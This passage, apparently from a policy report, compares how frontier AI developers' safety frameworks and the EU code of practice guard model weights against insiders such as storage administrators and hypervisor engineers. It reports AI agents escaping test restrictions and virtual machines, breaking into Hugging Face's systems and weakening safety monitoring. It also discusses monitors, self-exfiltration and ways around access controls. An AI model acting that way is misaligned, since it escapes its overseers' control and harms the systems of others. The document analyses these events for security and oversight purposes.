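- a search for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

Checks on personnel might deter a dishonest storage administrator, and the insider risk team might catch her, but nothing in the examples would stop her from copying the weights on her own. Google DeepMind mentions measures to prevent "unilateral access" only at level 3, and isolation of the weights and better data centre security only at level 4. It therefore covers insiders one level before it adds controls to limit what they can do, whereas RAND introduces both at SL3.

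Google DeepMind's reason for choosing 2+ for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has a similar gap. It argues that the people who would gain most from a model that helps with such weapons have few resources, so they are unlikely to be as capable of theft as RAND's OC3 groups. This is plausible for a small terrorist group that attacks from outside. But OC3 also includes lone insiders, who need few resources because they already have access. A thief might also sell or leak the weights to people who couldn't have stolen them.

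Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want a model for its cyber capabilities, but it considers higher security levels probably unwarranted because defenders could automate their own work and society could adapt after a theft. The framework has only one cyber threshold, so the recommendation stays at 2+ however good the model becomes at hacking, unless it also reaches an AI research threshold.

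### Google's own infrastructure staff

Google runs its own data centres, so it employs many of the people who would work for a cloud provider in Anthropic's case. Google's hypervisor engineers are insiders in the ordinary sense, so the dispute over whether a partner's staff count as insiders mostly doesn't apply. Some guards, electricians and repair staff may still work for contractors. "Personnel" is broad enough to include them, but Google DeepMind doesn't define "sensitive access", which could mean access to the weights or to any machine that holds them.

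Google's ownership of its data centres also removes one outside check on its staff. A developer that rents machines from Google can use the Access Transparency log to see some of what Google's staff do, but for its own models Google is both the developer and the operator.

Google DeepMind also wants to prevent "unauthorized modification" of the weights, which would include an administrator secretly replacing a model with an altered version. But RAND's levels cover only theft, so citing a RAND level does not show how well the system should resist this kind of tampering.

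Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to excluding infrastructure staff in a passage about misuse by insiders. Google DeepMind judges that baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, already deal with this risk for its weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds, and that no additional measures are necessary. The passage appears in the part on model use, so it probably concerns employees who misuse a model rather than steal it. For example, a cluster administrator might secretly run a model without its filters. Access restrictions may do little to stop her because her job requires access to the machines.

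The marks below describe Google DeepMind's framework as a whole. Many depend on its reference to Google's Secure AI Framework. Google DeepMind says this general approach builds security into "every layer" of its AI systems, from data and infrastructure to applications.

| Layer | Mark for the layer | Mark for its staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application permissions and query log | Named | Implied | Identity and access management; monitoring of inputs and outputs |
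| Operating system and cluster | Implied | Implied | Hardened infrastructure at levels 3 and 4 |
| Hypervisor | Implied | Implied | "Every layer"; hardened infrastructure |
| Firmware and management controllers | Implied | Implied | "Every layer"; hardened infrastructure |
| Storage, backups and keys | Implied | Implied | Preventing theft of weights; isolating them at level 4 |
| Building and hardware | Named | Implied | Better data centre security at level 4 |

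"Staff implied" rests mainly on the words "insider threats" and "personnel with sensitive access", which apply from level 2+.

Google DeepMind also checks its security less formally than its other safeguards. When a model reaches a critical capability level, the company supplements its assessment of the deployment safeguards with a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For security, the framework mentions penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and "other kinds of assessments". It doesn't specify whether any test starts with a storage administrator's account or a technician's physical access to the rack.

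According to its web page *Frontier safety*, Google DeepMind publishes evaluation results and mitigation plans in safety reports on its models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The framework does not require those reports to state which security level protects a model. Its disclosure section says only that Google DeepMind aims to inform governments when a model poses an unmitigated material risk to public safety, and that it may consider telling other organisations. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed level 2+ as an improvement but criticised the governance section as thin and the framework's reliance on internal judgement. The criticism has some force for measures covering infrastructure staff, since Google DeepMind both chooses them and decides whether they are adequate.

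### OpenAI's list of controls

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model creates a qualitatively new kind of threat. OpenAI applied these thresholds to GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026.

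For any model that reaches High, OpenAI requires the security controls in an appendix. They fall under six headings:

- **Threat modelling**: OpenAI identifies external and internal threats and regularly updates its analysis.
- **Defence in depth**: several layers of protection include physical and data centre security, divided networks, isolated workloads and encryption.
- **Access management**: people get only the access their jobs require, log in with more than one proof of identity, and use devices that OpenAI manages. OpenAI logs and reviews their access.
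- **Development and supply chain**: OpenAI reviews code, approves and records changes to its systems, buys hardware and software from reputable sources, and vets suppliers continuously.
- **Operations**: staff monitor security logs at all hours, fix known flaws and test the defences.
- **Auditing**: outside auditors regularly validate the controls, and OpenAI summarises its findings publicly.

OpenAI's framework is slightly unclear about whether the listed practices are requirements or examples. It introduces the list with "We will require the following practices", but the appendix's introduction describes everything in the appendix as illustrative examples. The framework's main table refers readers to this list for the "High standard", so the more natural reading is that the practices are required and OpenAI decides the details.

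OpenAI says the controls protect against "external and internal adversaries" but, unlike RAND, does not rank them by skill or resources. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, objected that the framework does not state which attackers the security should withstand. This omission makes the commitment hard to break. If a contractor stole the weights, OpenAI could still have carried out every practice on the list. If OpenAI had instead committed to SL3's outcome, an easy theft by an insider would be strong evidence that it had not met the commitment.

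The measures on OpenAI's list might not stop one of its own storage administrators from copying a backup of the weights. Access rules limit her to what her job requires, but her job requires access to the storage. Multi-factor authentication confirms her identity, and the log records that she connected. The monitoring team might notice a large transfer, although large transfers are normal in her work. Several people should approve changes to critical infrastructure, but copying a backup may not count as a change.

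Encryption could stop her if someone else held the key. The list has no specific rule about who holds keys, but it calls for separation of duties, which means that no one person can complete a sensitive task alone. If OpenAI applies that principle to storage and keys, she would need an accomplice. OpenAI also says that access to High models "may require additional approvals", but doesn't say whether hers would.

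The table shows which listed controls go beyond deciding who may log in and recording that they did.

| Layer | Mark for the layer | Mark for its staff | Controls beyond access management and logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application permissions and query log | Named | Implied | Security reviews and testing of products |
| Operating system and cluster | Implied | Implied | Approval of infrastructure changes by several people; fixes for known flaws |
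| Hypervisor | Implied | Implied | Workload isolation; the approval rule, if OpenAI runs the hypervisor |
| Firmware and management controllers | Implied | Implied | Hardware from reputable sources; "hardware-backed security" |
| Storage, backups and keys | Implied | Implied | Encryption, without a rule on who holds the keys |
| Building and hardware | Named | Implied | "Physical and datacenter security", without details |

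OpenAI lists more measures at a lower threshold than Google DeepMind does. As soon as a model reaches High, OpenAI requires physical security and requires several people to approve infrastructure changes. Google DeepMind mentions better data centre security only at its highest recommended level. But OpenAI doesn't list background checks on staff, which Google DeepMind includes among its examples at level 2+.

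OpenAI also commits partly by reference to other standards. It says its practices "align with" several frameworks, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue that the draft SL5 standard builds on. But organisations choose which of the catalogue's controls to apply, and OpenAI does not specify its choice, so a reader can learn little from this statement about whether an outside technician needs an escort.

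OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, has a chapter on security. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondhand summary, lists encryption of the weights and approval by several people among the framework's measures. If copying weights out of storage requires that approval, it would restrain the administrator more than anything in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

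### OpenAI's publications about its infrastructure

OpenAI published proposals in 2024 that covered more of the underlying infrastructure. The Decoder summarised them as trusted computing for AI accelerators, network and tenant isolation, better data centre security, AI-specific audits, AI tools for defence, and continued security research. OpenAI said it was working to implement the measures and offered a million-dollar grant programme to involve other researchers.

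Trusted computing for accelerators matters most here because it could protect weights from people who control the host, which is also a goal of the draft SL5 standard. Tenant isolation, which separates customers who share a machine, offers much less protection against the machine's operator.

The Preparedness Framework's closest wording is "hardware-backed security", which OpenAI mentions for access to critical resources. That could equally mean protected accelerators or the physical keys that employees use to log in. OpenAI's 2024 proposals suggest that the accelerator itself would enforce some of the limits on administrators, but the framework is unclear about whether OpenAI requires this. The proposals are good evidence that OpenAI considered the problem, but it did not make them a condition for developing High models.

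In 2024, OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* described the architecture and operations the company already used to train its models, including how it protected their weights. OpenAI warned that the details would change. The system ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and used Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. According to Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* (2024), the main protections were identity management, role-based access, secure networking, and controls on how new code enters the system, with several layers of protection for the weights.

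Most of these measures work at the level of the application, operating system or cluster. Because OpenAI used Azure, at least some of the people working beneath those layers were Microsoft's. The only control in the Preparedness Framework that clearly concerns a cloud provider's staff is the continuous vetting of third-party suppliers. Like RAND's supplier rule, it applies to the supplier as a company, not to its individual engineers. OpenAI's rule that "employees" must use managed devices does not naturally cover those engineers either.

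In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI has since urged governments to require developers, inference providers (services that host and run models), deployers and users to secure the systems they control. A legal duty on inference providers could cover staff whom the developer does not employ, but a general duty to secure a system would not specify what the provider must do about its own administrators.

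### What a Critical rating requires

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber capability, its first model at that level, and later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

The Preparedness Framework contains no security controls for this rating. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This rule could be very strict because it stops work altogether, but any protections covering weights, administrators or buildings would depend on what OpenAI then specifies.

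OpenAI had to apply it within weeks. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra and was introducing stricter controls, including isolated testing environments, limits on network access, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

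OpenAI had already made changes because its models had escaped their restrictions during internal tests of hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes two weeks without reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release, while the company strengthened its research systems. Many Astra workloads were still on hold, but some training and testing met the requirements and continued.

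On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It had restarted its largest training run four days earlier.

Whether this followed the framework depends on what counts as specifying a standard. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements for research. If these requirements amounted to a Critical standard, OpenAI could continue any work that complied with them. On a stricter reading, partial implementation was not enough, and OpenAI should have halted all development of Astra until it had a finished standard. Its announcements describe the requirements mainly through examples, so outsiders can see that OpenAI tightened security but cannot check the result against a standard.

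Several of the new controls would also restrict infrastructure staff, although OpenAI introduced them mainly because of what its models could do. The internal-use section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption and "enhanced access controls" for Astra checkpoints but does not state who holds the encryption keys.

OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, which are powerful permissions that an account always has. This could mean that fewer administrators can copy the weights on any given day. Stronger isolation from the internet would make it harder to send a copy out over the network, but would not stop a technician from removing a disk. Better security logging could record administrators' actions if it covers their systems and they cannot edit the logs.

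The most extensive new control, OpenAI's monitoring of Astra, would not catch any of these people. Like a query log, it has nothing to record when someone copies a stored checkpoint without running the model. The system monitors all use of Astra with tools, including the model's written reasoning, and pages staff when it detects a possible violation of a critical boundary. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

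OpenAI's description of the risk has the same emphasis. *Path to Astra* names two routes to severe cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. The first route would in principle include a thief with a stolen copy, but the protections OpenAI describes for it are trained refusals, filters and account monitoring, which do little against a stolen copy. Preventing theft by staff therefore depends on separate security controls, and OpenAI published much less about those.

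Google DeepMind recommends level 2+ for models that reach its cyber threshold, with no stronger level for a model that can attack hardened systems unaided. OpenAI's framework requires a halt for such a model until a new standard exists. OpenAI's response is more cautious on paper, but Google DeepMind at least states in advance which level applies.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework for documenting safety before major training runs. OpenAI's November overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, is organised around containing, testing and monitoring models, so a new framework could well cover dangerous models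 in more detail than infrastructure staff.

### Software agents with administrator rights

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. An AI agent that manages servers may have the same permissions as a human administrator, so it could copy weights, change a log or disable a control.

The Preparedness Framework does not call such agents insiders. OpenAI deals with them in a separate part of the appendix, on misaligned models, meaning models whose behaviour departs from what their developers intend. A model with High cyber capability must have safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally. The framework suggests several:

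- limit the agent's credentials and its access to files and networks
- have another AI model watch for harmful actions
- require a person to approve actions
- record every action in a database that nobody can edit

These suggestions are more specific than OpenAI's controls on people. For employees, the list requires OpenAI to log and review access, but it doesn't require a log that administrators cannot alter, which RAND asks for starting at SL2. OpenAI could also apply an uneditable record and a second person's approval to a storage administrator, since neither control is specific to software. However, its suggestions for agents are only examples, so the framework doesn't guarantee that these controls will apply to every agent.

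The separation could cause trouble when a person and an agent share an account. If an administrator lets an agent run backup jobs under her login, the access log may show only her name. A reviewer might find nothing unusual in a copy that the agent made without her knowledge. A dishonest administrator could also tell the agent to make the copy for her. OpenAI's section on misaligned models covers "subversion by an adversary", which would naturally include her, but only if the company treats its own staff as possible adversaries when it designs controls on agents.

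OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) also reports that its agents escaped hardened virtual machines during testing. That work treats the hypervisor as a barrier that contains the model, but an engineer who maintains the hypervisor is already outside that barrier.

Anthropic's current policy, by contrast, counts AI systems among insiders. Google DeepMind does not call them insiders, but says its security measures also protect against a model that tries to copy itself out. It recommends the same RAND-based levels for that threat as for human thieves, though it acknowledges that RAND did not design its scale for the AI research thresholds. With a commitment that covers both threats, a developer can ask whether an administrator's account should have been able to copy the weights without first deciding who was using it.

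## What do Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and other developers commit to?

Nine more developers appear on METR's December 2025 list of companies with frontier safety policies, and most of them cover infrastructure staff only in general terms such as "insider threats". Amazon is the clear exception, with an appendix to its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* that describes data centre teams, hypervisors and firmware. Microsoft promises protection against insiders and refers to RAND's levels in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), but gives few details. Both companies also host other developers' models, and neither applies its frontier safety policy to them.

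The table quotes the wording that comes closest to covering infrastructure staff. It includes Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect in June. The last five rows use METR's quotations. Layers that a company doesn't name are marked "implied", except for Naver, which is silent on all six.

| Developer | Version | On insiders | On buildings, hardware or suppliers | Layers named | Mark for staff |
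|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Undated, published in 2025 | "careful monitoring for insider threats" | "individuals and teams who build and operate our data centers" | All six | Named |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" | "infrastructure, model, and system layers" | Application permissions | Implied |
| Meta | Version 2, 7 April 2026 | "internal and external threat actors" | None | Application permissions | Implied |
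| xAI | 30 June 2026 | "insider threats" | None | Application permissions | Implied |
| Cohere | As quoted in December 2025 | "insider threats" | "cloud infrastructure" | Application permissions | Implied |
| G42 | As quoted in December 2025 | "malicious individual or organization" | None quoted | None | Implied |
| Magic | As quoted in December 2025 | "Internal compartmentalization" | None quoted | Application permissions | Implied |
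| NVIDIA | As quoted in December 2025 | "essential personnel" | None quoted | Application permissions | Implied |
| Naver | As listed in December 2025 | None | None | None | Silent |

METR's quotations can make a policy look vaguer than it is. METR quotes the main text of Amazon's framework but not the appendix, which contains nearly all the wording on data centres, hypervisors and operators. The policies of Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA may also contain more detail in passages that METR didn't quote, or in newer versions. None of the twelve companies that METR counted as having a policy at the time was Chinese.

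### Amazon's rules for its own staff

Amazon separates physical access from software access. The teams that build and run its data centres cannot log in to the services that run there. Engineers get privileged access only to services they build or operate, and their permissions within a team depend on their role and whether they are on call.

Before a technician replaces a drive that holds part of a model, Amazon screens her and approves her for that kind of work. Cameras and other systems monitor her visit, and Amazon keeps the access records for at least ten years. If she steals the old drive, she gets only encrypted data, because Amazon encrypts model data and training checkpoints and manages the keys through a separate service. To decrypt it, she would need help from someone who can use the key, and under Amazon's rules that should be a person in a different job.

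Amazon also limits the staff who run its machines through software, and reports that for some core services it has "entirely eliminated all human access to service hosts". These services include the key management service and all rented servers that use Nitro, Amazon's system of security hardware and firmware. Every AWS machine that trains or runs AI models on accelerators is built on Nitro. If the design works as Amazon describes, an administrator cannot log in to such a machine and read the model weights from its memory.

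Amazon's examples of these services don't include a storage service. For services outside the group, operators normally use tools that fetch logs and run commands Amazon has approved in advance. In an emergency, they may get direct access after checks, and Amazon then logs everything they do and sets alarms on "a number of sensitive local operations". A storage administrator may therefore have more freedom than a colleague who runs the model's servers, although encryption should still protect the weights if she can't use the key.

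Nitro moves most of a hypervisor's work onto separate hardware, and Amazon designed it so that nobody can log in to that hardware. Engineers still write its firmware. Amazon requires two people for every code change, which presumably includes firmware, so a dishonest engineer would need to deceive or recruit a reviewer. Amazon doesn't say who can release new firmware to the machines. It also doesn't mention management controllers or backups, though it encrypts temporary copies made for experiments.

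Outside manufacturers build most of Amazon's servers. Amazon vets the component suppliers and ships finished racks to central warehouses around the world rather than directly to a particular region. This makes it harder for someone at a factory who wants to target one data centre to know which racks to tamper with.

This is more than Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI publish about infrastructure staff in their policies, but most of it describes what Amazon does now. Amazon introduces the appendix as a summary of existing baseline controls, so it could probably drop a control without breaking a commitment. It does commit not to deploy a model above one of its capability thresholds without appropriate safeguards. That condition does little against theft, because a thief can take a model before it is deployed. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies,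 but not in Amazon's.

Amazon also doesn't specify how capable an attacker its controls should stop. An auditor could use the appendix to check whether a control exists, but would have no target for judging whether the controls together are strong enough.

### Microsoft's promise about insiders

Microsoft sets a security target but specifies few controls. If a model poses a high risk before safeguards, Microsoft promises security measures "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". This is close to the outcome that defines RAND's SL3. Microsoft refers to RAND's levels as a guide to how strongly it should protect unreleased weights and critical infrastructure, but it doesn't commit to a particular level.

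Microsoft's promise has no exception for staff with access to the machines, unlike the version of Anthropic's policy that excluded sophisticated insiders. But the word "most" in the promise may apply to insiders as well as to cybercrime groups. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 employees could conceivably try to steal a model and 950 of them had no route to the weights, ordinary permissions would already stop 95 percent of these insiders. The remaining 50 could include every host and storage administrator, and Microsoft could still argue that it was protected against most insider threats.

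Microsoft gives three examples of what it requires at this level:

- It restricts access to the weights of its most capable models, except for core research and for safety and security teams.
- It uses several layers of controls, in case some of them fail, and encrypts the weights.
- It tests its defences with red teams that imitate the relevant kinds of thief, and uses outside testers where appropriate.

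The teams that keep their access don't include operations staff. Read literally, the first example would require Microsoft to stop its administrators from reading the weights, perhaps by encrypting the weights with keys they can't use. But as with RAND's limits on access, Microsoft could apply the rule only to people who have formal permission to use the weights. Since insiders are one of the threats at this level, the red team should also run a test that starts with an employee's access, but Microsoft doesn't specify which employee's.

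Microsoft covers the lower layers in one general statement. Because it runs the infrastructure for its own models, it takes what it calls a "full-stack" approach, with safeguards for the infrastructure as well as for the model and the system around it. That would naturally include hypervisors, firmware and buildings. Microsoft also refers to several outside standards, including NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, but doesn't list which of the catalogue's controls it has chosen.

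Microsoft acknowledges that security practices for a model with a critical risk still need to mature. It writes that its requirements "will likely include" tamper-resistant workstations for developers, with more logging, and physical limits on the bandwidth between the systems that hold the weights and the outside world. The bandwidth limit resembles RAND's output limit at SL4. Microsoft commits more firmly to pausing development and deployment if it identifies a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate.

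### Models that belong to other developers

OpenAI has trained models on Microsoft's Azure, and Amazon and Microsoft offer Anthropic's Claude to their cloud customers. In each case, the cloud provider's staff maintain machines that process another company's weights.

Amazon's and Microsoft's frontier policies don't cover other developers' models that the two companies only host and sell access to. Amazon limits its framework to models it develops. Microsoft describes its policy as governing "first party" development. The only outside models it also assesses are those it fine-tunes with more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

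Neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft's policy therefore sets rules for how a Microsoft engineer maintains machines that hold OpenAI's weights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires it to vet suppliers but has no rules for a supplier's individual engineers, while Microsoft's framework would cover the engineer only for work on Microsoft's own models. An AWS engineer who maintains machines that hold Claude's weights is in a similar position, since Anthropic's current plans don't mention cloud providers' employees either.

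Many of the same controls probably also protect hosted weights, including Claude's, because Amazon describes Nitro, the separation of duties and the entry rules as features of its whole cloud. But Amazon doesn't promise this in its frontier policy. A developer that wanted such a promise would have to look at AWS's general documents or negotiate a contract.

AWS is more direct in those general documents. *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes the newer system that runs models on Bedrock. AWS says Mantle's design "eliminates any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data". Customer data here would mainly be users' questions and the model's answers, whereas the weights belong to the company that supplied the model. But AWS adds that the parts of Mantle that handle model weights are backed by attestation. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*,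 AWS also advertises "protection for model weights" as a feature of Mantle since its launch.

AWS also limits its operators' access by contract. In slides for a conference on confidential computing, AWS (2026) states that its service terms restrict operators' access on Nitro, and describes this as "Legally binding, not just technical documentation". This gives a developer that rents servers terms it can enforce, which a frontier safety policy generally does not. If a developer sells its model through Bedrock, however, the weights sit in accounts that AWS controls, so the developer would want its own agreement to mention them. Either way, the right to sue belongs to the customer, and compensation wouldn't undo a theft.

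These controls restrict individual operators. The dispute over Anthropic's policy was about a harder case, where the host's executives support the theft and can change the systems that restrict everyone else.

Microsoft's frontier framework contains no equivalent statement about Azure's operators or its customers' weights. A developer using Azure has to rely on its contract with Microsoft and on Microsoft's ordinary cloud security rules.

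### Developers that mostly promise to control access

Access control is the only kind of measure Meta names for protecting weights. For a high-risk model, it will start "protocols for heightened access controls", along with unspecified security protections against tampering and theft. It also maintains baseline controls against internal and external attackers for the frontier models it releases under the framework. Meta goes beyond RAND's levels by including tampering, and "internal" attackers would include a storage administrator. But access controls are the measure she is most likely to get around, since her job already gives her access to the files.

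Meta's wording is weaker for more dangerous models. At the critical threshold, Meta promises heightened access controls only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a condition it doesn't attach at the high threshold. This would let Meta cite cost as a reason to limit access controls at the critical threshold but not at the high one, though it presumably doesn't intend to protect critical models less well.

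The April 2026 version also removed a limit on the number of people with access, so more people may have access to a critical model than before. The earlier version, as quoted by METR, restricted a critical model to "a small number of experts" and a high-risk one to a core research team. Neither limit is in the current table of thresholds. Meta also used to stop development at the critical threshold, but under the new version it continues if it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk enough. Meta explains that strictly limiting access to the weights is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers need to work with the model.

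Readers may learn more from Meta's reports on individual models. Meta promises that each will outline how it protects the weights against internal and external threats, though it may redact trade secrets. Some of these models will need no such protection after release, because Meta sometimes publishes weights for anyone to download.

xAI has a broader list of attackers. It will maintain a documented "Security Goal" that covers sophisticated non-state attackers, insiders and state-sponsored groups, and will review it at least once a year. xAI doesn't promise to publish this document. It lists encryption of the weights, role-based access and real-time monitoring against unauthorised transfers. Monitoring could catch an administrator who sends a copy over the network, if someone else controls the monitoring system.

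xAI has also given up a claim that outsiders could have tested. In the older policy that METR quotes, xAI had standards "sufficient to prevent" a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. A lone backup operator with a grudge is a motivated non-state attacker, so an easy theft by one would have shown the claim to be false. In the current framework, xAI names insiders explicitly but describes its measures only as designed to protect against them.

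xAI's reference to an outside standard may cover more than its own text does. It bases its security on NIST's SP 800-171, a set of requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified US government information. Those requirements include physical protection, the supervision of maintenance staff and the screening of personnel. xAI also uses SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. A technician at an xAI data centre could therefore come under fairly detailed rules, but xAI only "adopted" its standards "based on" NIST's, and doesn't list which requirements it took over.

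The remaining policies, as METR quotes them, differ mainly in how they describe access:

- **Cohere** gives staff access "just in time", meaning only when they need it, and restricts internal access to unreleased weights more tightly still.
- **Magic**, a start-up that develops AI for programming, bases its measures on RAND's 2024 report. It will divide up access to its training systems, code and weights, but only once it has evidence that its models are proficient in the dangerous areas it tracks.
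- **NVIDIA** will at first restrict the weights of a frontier model to "essential personnel". A company could reasonably count the people who keep the servers running as essential, or leave them out.
- **G42**, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, promises outcomes and has four security levels of its own.

G42's levels are easy to confuse with RAND's. At G42's level 2, it should be highly unlikely that a malicious individual or organisation, such as a state-sponsored group, could obtain the weights. RAND's SL2 covers neither insiders nor leading state-backed groups, and Google DeepMind also promises much less at its level 2+. But G42's promise is so strong for a level it calls "intermediate" that a reader should want evidence before relying on it.

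NVIDIA's staff also matter to other developers' security, because the company designs many of the accelerators that run those developers' models, and the draft SL5 standard depends on such chips having genuine firmware. An NVIDIA firmware engineer could therefore be an infrastructure-level insider for a developer that doesn't employ her. NVIDIA's restriction on access to weights concerns the models it assesses itself and wouldn't apply to her work on the chips.

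### Industry guidance

The main industry report on safeguards would give little help to a company that wanted to write more specific rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published the report in 2025. It covers measures members use or study to reduce severe risks from their models: changes to training data, trained refusals, filters, user checks and information sharing with governments. It expressly excludes "organizational security, risk governance, and safety culture".

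That is a reasonable way to limit a long technical report, and the Forum acknowledges that developers also have to consider the security of the surrounding infrastructure. But the Forum lists several subjects that other reports in the series cover or will cover, such as risk thresholds and outside assessments, and organisational security isn't one of them. The report's chapter on access control is about deciding which users may access a model and which of its abilities they may use. For guidance on hypervisor engineers or data centre technicians, a developer would need to turn to RAND, NIST or the draft SL5 standard.

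## What must developers publish about insider security under the EU code and US state laws?

The EU's code of practice requires the most on insider security, but developers send most of what they write under it to a regulator, and the public gets at most a summary. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they protect their weights from "internal or external parties", but let them redact details to protect their security. None of the three mentions hypervisor engineers or storage administrators, so a developer can probably comply without telling the public how it controls these staff.

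### What the EU code counts as an insider threat

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to manage the severe risks those models create. Providers can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list, so it has to show compliance by other means. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

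The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out its security rules in a chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Signatories must protect a model and its physical infrastructure until they publish the weights or securely delete them. The rules don't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download.

Each signatory sets a "Security Goal", which states which attackers its security should stop. The goal must include insider threats and "non-state external threats", which the code describes as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the target. These attackers are very close to the criminals in RAND's OC3, a category that also includes insiders. The code therefore requires protection against both OC3 groups.

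The code defines "insider threats" as hostile operations by people or AI systems "with access to sensitive organisational resources", and also includes accidental leaks. Its examples include senior management, a senior researcher, other disgruntled employees, and spies who have infiltrated the company. The definition depends on access, not employment, so on a natural reading it would cover a cloud provider's hypervisor engineer. That makes it closer to Karnofsky's view of insiders than to Habryka's. But all the human examples appear to be people inside the developer, and a signatory could argue that a cloud provider's machines are not its own "organisational resources".

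The definition is hard to reconcile with Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which was still in force when the EU rules began to apply. In the passage Habryka quoted, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, whom it defined by their access to systems that process the weights. Under the code, such access makes someone an insider threat. The code lets signatories phase in security measures as their models become more capable, which might justify weaker protection against these people for a time, but it has no exception that removes them from the security goal.

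### The measures and how a signatory may depart from them

The code pairs each objective with at least one measure for achieving it. These are the pairs that matter most for infrastructure staff:

| Subject | Objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Account for every stored copy | A secure register of all devices and locations that hold weights |
| Stored weights | Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Access controls on storage devices, with alerts |
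| Stored weights | Prevent access in storage and transport | Encryption, with keys on a Trusted Platform Module (a security chip) |
| Weights in use | Prevent unauthorised access | Confidential computing "as appropriate" |
| Buildings | Prevent unauthorised physical access | Entry for required staff only, and regular inspections |
| Interfaces | Prevent unnecessary access | Explicit approval of each person and program, checked at least every six months |
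| Interfaces | Make theft harder | Limits on the rate of output, for example |
| Interfaces | Reduce the risk from insiders and hijacked accounts | Fewer people with access through unhardened interfaces |
| Insiders | Stop hostile people from gaining access through work | Background checks on employees and contractors |
| Insiders | Make staff aware of the risk | Training in recognising and reporting insider threats |
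| Assurance | Test network and physical access | Frequent attacks by a red team |
| Assurance | Test the measures against insiders | Periodic "personnel integrity testing", which the code does not define |

The background checks cover a storage administrator who works for the developer, because they apply to anyone who might reasonably gain access to unreleased weights. The register should include her backup store, which closes a gap in RAND's benchmarks, where backups have no separate measure. If she copies the weights to her own drive, an alert should go off, but perhaps not if she copies them to another server the company manages. Encryption is the strongest obstacle on the list, provided she can't use the key.

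The code is less clear about a cloud provider's staff. The measure on buildings covers data centres whoever owns them, and the register covers copies in all locations. The background checks extend to "contractors", but their stated purpose is to stop hostile people from gaining "work-related access with the Signatory". A technician employed by a cloud provider doesn't work for the signatory, and the code doesn't specify whether the provider must check her instead.

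The code's insider threats explicitly include AI models that copy themselves out or commit sabotage. To stop models from copying themselves out, it lists sandboxes, such as virtual machines. To prevent sabotage of training and use, it lists checking the training data for tampering. That check wouldn't catch an administrator who secretly replaced a finished model, because she wouldn't need to touch the training data. The code's objective is broad enough to cover this, though, so a signatory should have some other measure against it.

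A signatory may replace a listed measure with one that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For example, it could keep its encryption keys in a dedicated key server instead of on the listed chip. A developer could also rely on the words "as appropriate". If it considered confidential computing inappropriate for its machines, it could argue that it had not departed from the list and so did not have to justify the omission. The AI Office could still object, since the code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for reducing the risk.

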